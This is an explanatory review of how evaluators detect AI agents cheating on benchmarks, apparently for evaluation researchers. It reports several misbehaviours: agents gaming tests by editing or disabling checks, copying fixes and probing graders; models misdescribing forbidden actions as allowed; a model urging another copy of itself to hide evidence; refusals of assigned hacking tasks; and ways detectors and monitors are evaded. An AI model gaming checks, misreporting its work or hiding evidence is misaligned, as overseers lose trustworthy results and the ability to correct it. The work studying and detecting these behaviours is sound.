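| SWE-bench Verified | Looking up or installing a newer version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabling checks in order to pass the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version | Crashing the server instead of exploiting the given vulnerability | 4.8% |

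Cybench consists of capture-the-flag tasks, in which the agent hacks a simulated system to find a hidden string called the flag. In CVE-Bench, the agent must attack a web application through one publicly listed vulnerability. Some agents used a denial-of-service attack, which overloads a server until it stops responding. That produced the outcome the grader checked for, so the run passed.

The percentages are shares of all runs, including failed ones. If agents had passed 20% of the CVE-Bench runs, for example, 4.8% of all runs would be almost a quarter of the passes.

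Low cheating rates from 2025 are also a poor guide to newer models. CAISI ran SWE-bench Verified with internet access and found almost no copied fixes, but Cursor's later audit found them in most of Claude Opus 4.8's successful runs on SWE-bench Pro. The two audits used different models, tasks and reviewers, any of which could have contributed to the gap.

### False alarms and unclear rules

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with overzealous reviewers, such as ones that flag every web search. People can discard false alarms afterwards, but they will probably never see a case that no reviewer flagged. When its three reviewers disagreed, CAISI looked for an unclear rule in the rubric and rewrote it.

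The reviewers became much more reliable once they had the intended solutions to the hacking tasks. Before that, they had often mistaken legitimate solutions for shortcuts, because designers hide flags in so many ways. They had also struggled to tell from the transcript whether the agent had passed, so CAISI gave them the score, which helped a lot too.

Some of the confusion came from CAISI's own instructions to the agents. They didn't forbid looking up Cybench flags online. For CVE-Bench, they forbade looking up anything more about the vulnerability, although CAISI considered it reasonable to download the program's source code. The new instructions allow that download, forbid looking up published attack code, and warn that crashing the server by other means counts as a failure. With the clearer rules, the reviewers raised fewer false alarms.

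Some agents in the table may therefore have done things that nobody had forbidden. Their passes still don't show the skill the benchmark is supposed to measure, but they are only weak evidence that the agents would ignore a clear rule.

CAISI calls its figures lower bounds, but its description of the tool gives neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate. As with AISI's figures, the label is justified only if there are few false alarms.

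### What a second audit reveals about the first

Someone who reads a small sample by hand would probably miss rare cheating. If 0.3% of runs pass by cheating, a person reading 100 random transcripts has a 26% chance of seeing at least one such run, and would need to read about 1,000 for a 95% chance.

Systematic audits also miss cases of cheating. In April 2026, a new audit of Cybench found that 16 of 464 passes were obtained by cheating, whereas earlier work had documented four. If all 16 did involve cheating, the earlier work had found at most a quarter of the cases.

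The overlap between two audits gives a rough estimate of the total number of cases, including those both missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. Suppose the first audit finds *a* cases, the second finds *b*, and *m* cases appear in both. The second audit then finds a share *m/a* of the first audit's cases. If it finds about the same share of all cases, the total is about *b* ÷ (*m/a*), or *ab/m*.

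With *a* = 4 and *b* = 16, the estimated total is 16 if the second audit found all four of the earlier cases, about 21 if it found three, and 32 if it found two. But four cases are too few for a reliable estimate, because an audit that catches only two thirds of all cheating would still catch all four about 20% of the time.

The method also assumes that the two audits miss cases independently. But both are likely to catch blatant cheating and miss subtle cheating. Their findings therefore overlap more than they would by chance, which makes the estimate too low. A trick that neither audit can recognise doesn't affect the estimate, so although a second audit can show that the first was incomplete, even perfect agreement between them wouldn't show that they had found everything.

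Repeating an audit requires the old transcripts. SWE-bench's maintainers publish the logs of runs submitted to its leaderboard, and CAISI notes that people used them to measure the effect of the repository-history leak after it was discovered. CAISI also learned from other evaluators' published logs that those evaluators were running the benchmark without internet access.

### AISI's count of attempts

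In July 2026, AISI published the study of cheating in hacking tests that includes the model's attempt to reach AISI's own systems. It counts any action outside the task's scope or against its rules as cheating. Agents in these tests may hack only the target. Common violations were searching the web for solutions, attacking other systems and probing the test software for the flag.

All five models made such attempts. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports them in 14.1% of runs for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475), 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview.

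GPT-5.4's rate comes from 475 runs, so its margin of sampling error is about 3 percentage points either way. If the other models had a similar number of runs, the differences among the three GPT models could easily be due to chance, while the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is probably real. AISI found no clear trend with capability and thinks how developers train a model matters more.

These rates are weak evidence of how much cheating inflated the scores. AISI staff manually review transcripts for all the capability results it publishes, and AISI knows of no case where a model cheated successfully without being caught. This is consistent with cheating attempts in 14% of runs, because many attempts fail and reviewers can discount a pass if they spot cheating. Reviewers may still have missed some successful cheating.

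A reviewer model that read only the agents' written reasoning could have caught at most 13% of Claude Opus 4.7's cheating attempts and 60% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The Decoder reports that Opus, which decides for itself how much reasoning to write before each action, wrote none in 87% of its cheating cases. In 40% of Sol's cases, the reasoning gave no sign of the forbidden action.

Asking the models afterwards was also unreliable. Even when a model acknowledged the action, it often described it as allowed. AISI says this could be a genuine misunderstanding. But in some runs the model had considered in its reasoning whether an action would be cheating, and then took it.

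### How METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on the cheating

Once evaluators have found the cheating runs, they still have to decide how to score them. METR reports a model's 50% time horizon, which eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) describes as the time people need for tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can keep working. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the test has over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

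In its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

| How METR treats the cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
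|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

An invented example shows why the choice matters. Suppose the longest tasks in a test take people 12 hours, and an agent attempts ten of them. It solves three honestly, passes four by cheating and fails three. If the evaluator counts the cheating runs as failures, the agent's success rate is 30% and its horizon is below 12 hours. If the evaluator leaves them out, the rate is 50% (three of six) and the horizon is about 12 hours. If the evaluator counts them as successes, the rate is 70% and the horizon is above 12 hours, so the evaluator has to extrapolate because the test has no longer tasks.

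Each rule for scoring cheating runs has its own bias. Counting them as failures can understate the agent's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. When evaluators of coding agents blocked access to the published fixes, agents still solved roughly 70% of the tasks on which they had copied. Leaving the runs out discards data where it is scarcest, and METR had none left for several of its long tasks. It also overstates the agent's ability if the agent cheats mainly when it is stuck. Counting the runs as successes gives the agent credit for cheating.

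Repeating the affected tasks with the loopholes closed would give a better answer than any of these rules. METR doesn't consider any of its three numbers robust. It instead based its conclusion that the model was not far ahead of its rivals on other benchmark results, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI had to approve the report because METR had seen confidential information, but METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result. METR's next update on the subject, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported in November that capabilities were becoming harder to measure.

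METR found it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was so overt, because OpenAI had noticed the model's bad behaviour and reported it. If a future model showed much less bad behaviour, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. In one incident OpenAI reported, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. A drop in detected cheating is therefore good news only if the agent can't influence what goes into the log.

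### What a usable log contains

Different questions about a run require different parts of the record.

| Question | What the log needs |
|---|---|
| Was the action allowed? | All instructions to the agent, from the benchmark, the agent software and the model's provider |
| Did the agent obtain the answer? | Every command, file access and network request, with what came back |
| Did the cheating win the pass? | The agent's submission, the grader's rules and decision, and the intended solution |
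| Did the agent cause other damage? | The state of the files and databases before and after |
| Did the agent see the answer before it wrote its own? | Times and a single numbered order of events |

Parts of a transcript that look unimportant can matter later. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by researchers from AISI, CAISI, METR and other organisations, mentions a safety test called AgentHarm. Its error messages included the names of the folders in which the test ran, and one folder was named "benchmark". This revealed to the model that it was being tested, which researchers discovered only later. They would have missed it if the logs had left out error messages.

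The harness is the software that runs the agent, passes its commands to the tools and returns the results. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) built HarnessAudit on the principle that evidence should come from channels the agent can't manipulate, rather than from the agent's own account. The harness handles every request, so it can record an access that the agent leaves out of its report.

HarnessAudit writes each event as a new line in an append-only log, which means it never changes old entries. Each entry includes the time, a sequence number, and the agent's identity and role. An entry for a tool call also includes the tool's name, the exact inputs and the result. An entry for a message between agents also includes the sender, the recipient and the text. HarnessAudit also saves the state of the environment before and after the run.

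The agent never sees the list of forbidden actions used for scoring. The software loads the list after the run ends and compares it with the log using fixed rules. Anyone can apply new rules to the same log without running the agent again.

Whether the log is independent of the agent depends on the set-up. When HarnessAudit tests the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, it builds its log from session files that those programs write. If an agent could edit those files, the log would be no more trustworthy than the agent.

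An agent with good logs can also score badly. Using the same harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.74 out of 1 for completing the tasks and 0.34 for staying within its permissions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.56 and 0.77. Ranking them by results alone would therefore reverse their order on permissions. But the permissions score loses 0.30 for each forbidden tool call and 0.15 for each unnecessary one, down to a minimum of zero for each type of access. Seven harmless but unnecessary lookups of one type therefore reduce that part of the score to zero, just as four forbidden ones do. An agent that does more work also has more chances to lose points.

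### "A win is a win"

Kirgis and colleagues answer three objections to reading logs. One is that only outcomes matter in the real world, so an agent that succeeds by an unexpected shortcut has shown it is capable. They reply that this confuses evaluation with deployment. A benchmark is meant to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, and the shortcut might stop working after a small change in the task or software.

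The reply works for copied answers but is weaker for the crashed servers in CVE-Bench. A company that wants to know whether an AI agent could take its website offline should count those runs as successes, since a real attacker wouldn't care which method worked. It should count them as failures if it wants to know whether the agent can exploit a particular vulnerability. CAISI warns that overly strict rules can make a model look less capable than it would be in realistic conditions.

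### Cost and reliability

Another objection is that reviewing long transcripts is expensive and relies on language models that make mistakes, so someone would have to check their reviews too. An organisation with a fixed budget might learn more by running more tests instead.

Reading every transcript by hand takes a lot of time. In an earlier review, AISI collected 6,390 transcripts from nine models on 71 hacking tasks, many of them over 10,000 words. If they averaged 10,000 words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 4,300 hours, or more than two years of full-time work. AISI's researchers read a sample and then used keyword searches and a language model to check for specific features.

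That review also showed that one model refused to engage with the task in at least 30% of its runs, often by typing its refusal into the tool for submitting flags. These runs counted as failed hacking attempts in the pass rate, although the model had hardly tried. More runs would have made the pass rate more precise without correcting this error.

Keyword searches are easy to run, but they miss a lot. Dubois and colleagues searched for refusals using words such as "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few cases, but models also phrased refusals in other ways, which varied from one generation to the next.

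Kirgis and colleagues argue that a reviewer model costs less than further test runs, though they give no figures. Their main reason is that a reviewer reads the transcript only a few times, whereas the agent processes the growing record at every step. Suppose a run has 200 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens. The agent processes 1,000 tokens at the first step, 2,000 at the second and 200,000 at the last, for a total of 20.1 million. Three reviewers who each read the finished transcript once process 600,000 tokens, about 3% as many. In practice the saving is smaller, because many providers charge less for text the model has already processed, and evaluators must repeat the review whenever they change the rubric.

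Checking transcripts also takes human work and time, as well as tokens. Kirgis and colleagues recommend comparing the reviewer's verdicts with human ones on transcripts that nobody used to develop the rubric, so people have to read those transcripts. AISI says that checking for cheating slows down its evaluations, which matters when a developer wants results before a release.

Kirgis and colleagues answer doubts about reliability by arguing that looking for one kind of behaviour in a finished text is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps. This is plausible when the behaviour is a web search or an edit to a test file, but Dubois and colleagues say that current reviewer models are worse at detecting subtle signs of reward hacking than explicit ones. A reviewer can therefore find examples worth fixing and still be too inaccurate to estimate how common cheating is, especially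 when cheating is rare, because most flags are then false.

### Auditing the tasks or auditing the runs

The remaining objection is that evaluators should fix their benchmarks so that nobody needs to read the logs. Kirgis and colleagues agree in theory but argue that designers cannot foresee every shortcut, particularly as tasks become longer and more open-ended.

CAISI's experience supports both sides. It found loopholes in its tests by reading transcripts, then closed many of them. It now runs coding tests offline, so it no longer has to search those transcripts for answers copied from the web. But a complete internet ban would have been wrong for the hacking tests, where agents also went online to install software, read documentation and look up the factors of large numbers. In those tests, CAISI lets agents install packages and visit approved sites, and still monitors their attempts to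 use the internet.

In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent inspect benchmarks for faulty tasks rather than cheating agents. One such fault is a task that tells the agent being tested to use a program that isn't installed. In a static audit, the auditing agent reads only the task, including its instructions, software and grading code. In a trajectory audit, it also reads recorded runs and test results.

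The static audit covered 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and found a major fault in 25.7% of the tasks. People checked 56 of its major findings and fully confirmed 73%, or 91% including those that were partly correct. The true share of seriously faulty tasks is probably lower than 25.7%, unless the audit missed many faulty tasks.

Wang and colleagues ran both static and trajectory audits on eight benchmarks. Reading the runs raised the share of tasks rated as having a major fault by 8.5 percentage points on average and lowered the share rated as having only minor faults by 2.4 points. The static audit found major faults in only about 53% of the tasks where the trajectory audit found them, and rated the rest as having minor faults or none.

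The trajectory audit and the static audit were useful for finding different problems. Runs revealed software that had changed since the designers wrote the task, and answers that leaked while the agent was working. Ambiguous descriptions and leaks in the test files were easier to see in the task itself. Designers can do a static audit before any agent attempts the task, so it makes sense to do that first and then read the early runs.

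Even the trajectory audit misses faults. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, independently repaired their tasks, and Wang and colleagues counted 21 separate faults among the substantive repairs. The trajectory audit had fully identified 14 of them, partly identified three and missed four.

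## Testing the reviewers on runs whose shortcuts are known

Wang and colleagues could count the faults their auditing agent missed because Terminal-Bench's maintainers had independently repaired the same tasks. Most audits have no independent list of known faults to compare against, and neither the Qwen Team nor CAISI gives a detection rate.

To measure a detection rate, researchers need runs in which they know whether the agent took a shortcut. They can have a model write such runs, plant shortcuts and have software record when the agent uses them, or collect many runs and label each one.

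### Runs written to contain a shortcut

Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) chose the first method in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 a list of 54 kinds of shortcut and had it write realistic conversations between a user and a coding agent. In one, the agent is supposed to make some code faster but changes a time limit instead. Other conversations contain no shortcut but take some thought to clear. Three software engineers reviewed the conversations and accepted about 81%. The resulting test set, TRACE, has 517 runs, 249 of them benign.

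Six models, all since replaced by newer ones, then looked for the shortcuts. The best, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it read runs one at a time and 63% when it read them side by side in groups. These scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 score for finding shortcuts and the F1 score for recognising clean runs, although the paper calls them detection rates.

On these 517 runs, a reviewer that never raised a false alarm but caught only about 12% of the shortcuts would score 45%, while tossing a coin for each run would score about 50%. Claude Opus 4.5 was extremely cautious. Every run it flagged contained a shortcut, but it missed most of the shortcuts. It also gained the most from comparing runs, improving by 34 points in groups of ten.

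Seeing several runs together probably helps a reviewer notice what is odd about one of them. Most of the improvement came from going from one run to five. Reviewers also got better at naming the shortcut when more of the group was benign. But a reviewer that sees ten runs may assume that some contain shortcuts and flag more of them. The published scores don't distinguish between these explanations, because they don't include a false-alarm rate for each model. The three best models all wrongly flagged the same 3.5% of benign runs, but each could have wrongly flagged many more that the others did not.

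On the runs they flagged, the models scored 0.6 to 0.95 out of 1 for naming mechanical shortcuts, such as editing tests or writing code for particular test cases. They scored only 0 to 0.4 for naming those that depend on context, such as using leaked information, misusing a tool or padding code with comments to make it look thorough. People did well on both kinds.

Deshpande and colleagues read 34 runs per model to find out why the models missed shortcuts. Some models cleared a run because the user had accepted the result, although the user may not have noticed the shortcut. Others trusted an agent that disclosed weaknesses in its code, or treated a fake solution as merely bad engineering.

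### Planted shortcuts with an automatic record

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, gave agents text games and a simulated file system that contains opportunities to cheat. In Wordle, for example, a hidden file contains the answer. Other games have a bug in their source code that the agent can exploit. In two-player games, the agent may find its opponent's instructions or a file that lets it insert text into what the opponent reads. The software handles every action, so it can record when an agent uses one of these shortcuts without anyone having to interpret the log.

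Agents used a planted shortcut in 17.2% of trials on average across 12 models and 21 games, where a trial is three games in a row. The rate ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. In separate experiments, agents generally cheated more when the game was harder, and an explicit ban reduced cheating but did not eliminate it.

These figures describe the agents' behaviour, but the same record could also be used to check the answers of a reviewer model that sees only the rest of the log. The record would identify the planted shortcuts exactly, but the software would mark a run that used an unforeseen one as free of cheating. It also counts opening the solution file as cheating, even if the agent was just opening every file it found.

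### HackTrace: labelling attempts at scale

In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 173,561 runs in which Qwen3-8B, a small open model, tried to solve programming-contest problems. The model had up to three turns to write code and see how the code did on the visible tests. In some runs it could edit the test file, and in others it could edit only its solution.

To get enough shortcuts, the researchers told the agent to pass the tests "by any means necessary". When the tests were read-only and the instructions didn't permit shortcuts, the agent took them in only 0.9% of 4,000 runs. But when it could edit the tests, removing the phrase made little difference. The agent took shortcuts in 19.5% of the runs without the phrase, compared with 16.3% of the test runs that included it.

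GPT-5.4 judged 136,900 of the runs, and a fixed rule labelled the rest as clean. At first, the researchers asked GPT-5.4 to judge only runs that passed or changed the visible tests, and skipped very short solutions. An audit showed that this missed many failed attempts, such as runs in which the agent emptied the test file and wrote no solution. Judging the omitted groups added 8,413 shortcuts, about a quarter of the final total. In a later check, a person working with a language model agreed with 97.0% of 305 labels.

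Failed attempts to cheat matter because a detector learns from its labels. Suppose an agent deletes a failing test but the run still fails because of another test. If only successful cheating is labelled as a shortcut, this run goes into the training data as an example of clean behaviour.

The researchers measured the effect with AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On problems with editable tests, detectors trained on all cheating attempts had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.998 for finding attempts. Detectors trained only on successful ones had an AUROC of 0.13 to 0.65, and six of the seven usually scored attempted cheating as less suspicious than honest work.

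### Reading activations instead of text

HackTrace's detector uses the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it writes each token. Simple classifiers look for patterns in them typical of shortcuts. The full version also uses 22 features of the final files, such as whether test cases have disappeared or whether expected outputs appear in the solution.

The table compares it with simpler detectors and with a reviewer model that reads the problem, the original tests and the final files. The AUROC compares only runs on the same problem. The next two columns give detection rates at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

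| Detector | AUROC | Shortcuts caught, all runs | Shortcuts caught, editable tests | Extra tokens | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations and file features | 0.997 | 99.3% | 98.2% | 0 | 8.4 ms |
| Activations only | 0.987 | 92.0% | 70.9% | 0 | 3.2 ms |
| File features only | 0.985 | 74.6% | 93.4% | 0 | 1.2 ms |
| Reviewer model | 0.785 | 68.4% | 6.2% | 1,140 | 35.7 ms |

The reviewer model was almost perfect at finding hard-coded answers in solutions that passed read-only tests, but it missed nearly all the edits to test files.

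However, the reviewer was a weak baseline. It was Qwen3-8B itself, answering yes or no without reasoning first and without any training for the task, whereas HackTrace's detector was trained on 133,009 labelled runs. The classifier that used only file features was trained on the same data and also beat the reviewer, so training accounts for much of the gap.

The labels also came from GPT-5.4, a reviewer model that reads text, although it was given the test results too. The 99.3% therefore mainly measures how well a detector that needs little compute reproduces the labels of a much stronger reviewer. Such a detector is useful for a developer who has to check millions of training runs and has access to the model's activations. The result isn't evidence that activations reveal shortcuts that a strong reviewer of the text would miss.

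Jiang and colleagues used detectors to penalise cheating during training. Strong penalties suppressed most of the cheating, but the model learned to evade a detector that relied on the wording of the model's code.

### AgentLens and lucky passes

The detectors so far look for forbidden or dishonest actions. *AGENTLENS* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) instead compares a coding agent's run with earlier runs that solved the same task. Its dataset has 2,614 runs by eight models on tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Of these tasks, 47 had at least five passing runs to compare with, which left 1,815 runs to score.

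AgentLens first labels each step as bookkeeping, exploring the code, changing it or checking the result. It then merges several passing runs into a branching map. If two runs begin by opening the same file and then make different edits, they share the first part of the map and split at the edit. The map never includes the run being scored.

Each run gets a score out of 100. Up to 65 points are for how closely the run matches the map, based on which steps the agent took and the order in which it explored, edited and checked. Another 25 are for making steady progress without going back or blindly repeating itself. The remaining 10 are for passing the tests. A lucky pass is a passing run that scores below 47.

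By this definition, 122 of the 1,136 passing runs, or 10.7%, were lucky. The share ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1. Software sorted the lucky passes into five groups:

- 42 reached a fix through repeated trial and error
- 41 appeared to contain only part of the fix
- 19 made a quick edit and never checked it
- 15 took a different but valid approach
- 5 kept exploring for far too long

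Few of these passes are illegitimate, since nobody forbade trial and error. A company might still not want to train a new model on such runs or use an agent that doesn't check its work. Better tests would catch the partial fixes.

One task, from the Python library Requests, accounts for 16 of the lucky passes. In one of those passes, GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a script to reproduce the bug but, according to the paper, never edited the library's source file. A sound test should not pass unfixed code, so either the tests are faulty or the log is missing an edit, and both would be more serious than a messy process.

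### What the AUROC of 0.766 measures

Sahoo and colleagues report that AgentLens separates passing runs from failing ones with an AUROC of 0.766, meaning that a randomly chosen passing run scores higher than a randomly chosen failing run about 77% of the time. A simpler method, which compares each run with the most similar earlier passing run, had a higher AUROC of 0.805 but gives less detail about where a run went wrong.

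Neither figure measures how accurately AgentLens finds lucky passes. The tests already show which runs passed, but there are no independent labels showing which passes were lucky. A higher AUROC wouldn't necessarily be better for this purpose. At an AUROC of 1, every passing run would score above every failing run, so a cut-off between the two groups would find no lucky passes.

The cut-off of 47 on the score that defines lucky passes is somewhat arbitrary. The researchers rounded it up from 46.4, which best separated passes from failures in a pilot study. But that figure came from a different version of the score, which gives no points for passing and weights the other parts differently. The AUROC was also calculated on that version.

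### Sound routes that look unusual

Under AgentLens, an agent could lose points for solving a problem in a better or simply different way. In one run, GPT-5.2-Codex reproduced a bug in Sphinx, a documentation tool, fixed it and checked the fix. The run covered 11.3% of the steps on the map, so AgentLens gave it a score of only 37 and classed it as a lucky pass.

The score gives unusual runs some protection. A passing run with full marks for steady progress has 35 points before any comparison, so it needs only 12 of the 65 points for likeness to avoid the lucky label. About 53% of all passes followed an efficient but atypical route, and most of those avoided the label. Excluding the 15 lucky passes that took a different but valid approach lowers the overall rate of lucky passes from 10.7% to 9.4% and doesn't change the order of the models.

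But there may be more than 15 sound runs with the wrong label. The software puts a run in that group only if it fits none of the other four, and it identifies partial fixes by their low overlap with the map. A complete fix by an unusual method could therefore be counted among the 41 "partial" ones. If all 41 were sound, the lucky rate would fall to 5.8%. People would have to read those fixes to determine how many are sound.

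The lucky rate also depends on which earlier runs are used to build the maps. It was 8.3% when the researchers rebuilt the maps from other random selections and left out runs by the model being scored. Scoring runs by their likeness to earlier ones can also favour the wrong behaviour. If most earlier agents had copied the published fix, a run that copied it would match the map well, while an honest attempt might match it poorly. A low score therefore justifies reading a run but is weak grounds for rejecting it.

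### Labels that follow their rules and misdescribe the run

A detector can apply its rule perfectly and still give the wrong impression. Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka studied this in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (October 2026). They had agents solve school maths problems with a calculator that had a 15% chance of returning a plausible wrong number each time it was used. The researchers knew exactly when this happened.

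One detector counted a result as verified only if the agent entered the same calculation again. In one run, the calculator gave 5 for 2 × 3. The agent, Claude Opus 4.8, continued with 6 and reached the right answer without using the calculator again or mentioning the error. The detector correctly found no repeated calculation, but a reader who sees "not verified" would not guess that the agent had corrected the calculator's error.

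Depending on the model, such silent corrections made up 10% to 85% of the faults whose outcome the software could determine. These shares are approximate because the software detects silent corrections partly by the absence of certain phrases.

The detector also made the opposite mistake. If an agent got stuck and repeated the same calculation, the detector counted that as verification. One of the researchers reviewed 81 runs for this label and disagreed with the detector on 14. In 12 of those, the detector had reported verification where there was none.

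The detector agreed with the human reviewer on 67 of 81 runs, or 83%. A detector that always answered "not verified" would have agreed on 75, or 93%, because the reviewer found real verification in only six runs. The detector labelled 16 runs as verified, and the reviewer agreed on only four of them. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.29.

This review is weakened by the fact that the reviewer chose the runs and could see the automatic labels. In a separate test, two people labelled 40 randomly chosen runs without seeing those labels. The detector agreed with them no better, with kappas of 0.28 and −0.18, and they agreed with each other at a kappa of only 0.29. Knowing exactly when the calculator failed was therefore not enough to establish whether an agent had checked its answer, because people don't agree on what counts as checking.

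Even an accurate label may not apply to another task. With the same calculator, three models repeated 41% to 70% of the faulty calculations in the maths problems but none in chemistry problems with less familiar numbers. Adeniji and colleagues recommend publishing each label with the evidence behind it and a note on whether the detector's question made sense for that run and whether a time limit or technical failure cut the run short.

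### From planted shortcuts to natural ones

Planted shortcuts are most informative when a reviewer misses them. If it overlooks edited test files in runs prepared for the test, nobody should rely on it to find similar edits in real runs. Catching the planted shortcuts is weaker evidence that the reviewer is reliable, because natural ones may be harder to spot or of a different kind.

Of the tests here, HackTrace's 4,000 runs without permission to cheat come closest to testing detection of natural shortcuts. The detector that used only activations caught 27 of the 37 shortcuts (73%, compared with 92% on the main test set) and flagged about 0.1% of the honest runs. This is encouraging, but 37 shortcuts on ten problems are too few for a precise estimate.

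Agents with permission to cheat also have no reason to hide it. In HackTrace's read-only runs, 93% of the cheating solutions had a comment naming the shortcut. An agent that expects a penalty might leave the comment out, and a reviewer that relies on such telltale words would then do much better in the test than in practice. The activation detectors still worked well on code without those words.

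New kinds of shortcut are even harder to detect. When Jiang and colleagues removed test tampering from the training examples, their main activation detector's AUROC for detecting test tampering fell to 0.76. On a different set of coding problems, it was only 0.63, although another version of the detector reached 0.92.

An evaluator can still use planted shortcuts to correct a reviewer's count of runs with shortcuts. Suppose a reviewer caught 80% of planted shortcuts in tests, wrongly flagged 1% of clean runs, and then flagged 40 of 1,000 real runs. If *x* of the real runs contain shortcuts, the expected number of flags is 0.8*x* + 0.01(1,000 − *x*). Setting this equal to 40 gives about 38 runs with shortcuts. If the reviewer catches only 40% of natural shortcuts, the estimate rises to about 77. To tell which estimate is closer, the evaluator needs people to read a separate sample of real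 runs closely, including unflagged ones.

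## Swapping the suspected source to see whether the result depended on it

Even a perfect reviewer could only tell from a log what an agent read, not whether the agent needed it. In the calendar example, the agent might have worked out the fix before it opened the maintainers' version. Exposure means the agent came across a source containing the answer, while dependence means its result would have been different if the source had contained something else. The most direct way to test for dependence is to change the source and run the agent again.

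### Why sorting existing runs is not enough

An easier approach is to compare runs in which the agent encountered a leak with runs in which it didn't. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* for Tongyi DeepResearch, a web-searching agent, on medical exam questions. On one benchmark, the agent was right 88.0% of the time when its search results included sites that publish exam questions or benchmark data, and 92.8% of the time otherwise. This is probably because it searched longer on hard questions and so came across more of those sites, not because the sites made it less accurate. The comparison assumes that both groups of questions are equally hard, which seems wrong here.

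*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit tool that flags a score as misleading only if the agent used a leak and the grader gave credit for the result. In a small test, the tool correctly cleared agents that had opened a held-out file without using it. On a science benchmark, answers that closely matched the source paper scored 0.850 on average, and the rest scored 0.403. But the runs weren't randomly assigned to these groups, so agents that found the paper may also have been more persistent in other ways.

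### One question under three conditions

Luo and Peng (2026), in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, designed a controlled experiment called AcquaBench. The same agent answers the same question under three conditions:

- **CLEAN:** the agent can search only the documents that the benchmark provides.
- **GOLD:** one of those documents also contains a sentence that gives the correct answer.
- **SHAM:** the same document contains the same sentence with a wrong answer of similar type and length.

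One question was who wrote the screenplay for Alain Resnais's second film. Under CLEAN, the small model Llama 3.1 8B took four steps and wrongly named Resnais and two other people. Under GOLD, a document ended with a sentence naming Alain Robbe-Grillet as the answer, and the model gave his name on its second step. Under SHAM, that sentence gave "Oldham County" as the answer instead, and the model repeated it.

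GOLD minus CLEAN measures how much the score rises when the correct answer is available, but some of that rise could have another cause. For example, the added sentence repeats words from the question, so the search engine may rank that document higher and the agent may find something else useful in it. The SHAM sentence has the same effect on the search but gives the wrong answer, so GOLD minus SHAM measures how much the score depends on the supplied answer being correct.

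An agent that could have answered correctly by itself may still trust the document. It then succeeds under CLEAN and GOLD but fails under SHAM, which widens the gap between GOLD and SHAM even though the agent didn't need the leak. GOLD minus CLEAN is therefore the better estimate of how much a leak inflates a score.

### Scores followed the planted answer

The questions come from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. Of 150 sampled questions, 135 were usable in the main test. Agents reached the documents through four channels, presented as a search engine, a lookup tool, a memory and another agent. All four search the same documents and return the same five best matches in different formats, so they are variations on one experiment rather than four independent ones. Each model has 540 results per condition.

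| Model | CLEAN | GOLD | SHAM | GOLD minus CLEAN | GOLD minus SHAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.0% | 70.9% | 45.0% | 18.0 points | 25.9 points |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 67.0% | 83.9% | 60.0% | 16.9 points | 23.9 points |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 72.0% | 83.3% | 64.3% | 11.3 points | 19.1 points |

These gaps are too large to be sampling error. But SHAM scores are 7 to 8 points below CLEAN, so about 30% to 40% of the gap between GOLD and SHAM comes from the wrong answer lowering scores rather than the correct one raising them.

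Leaked answers can also hide a difference between models. Under CLEAN, the larger Qwen model led the smaller one by 5.0 points, though this lead was uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 10.2). Under GOLD, it was 0.6 points behind, effectively a tie. The smaller model had failed more questions, so it had more to gain from reading the answers.

### When no single document gives the answer away

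Luo and Peng also tested a simple detector that needs only the log. For each document the agent read, the detector multiplies the share of the question's words found there by the share of the agent's answer found there. The run's score is the highest of these products. In the Resnais example under GOLD, one document contained all the question's words and the whole answer, so the run scored 1. In the main test, the detector distinguished honest successes from runs that had apparently succeeded only because of the leak, with an AUROC of 0.925 to 0.968.

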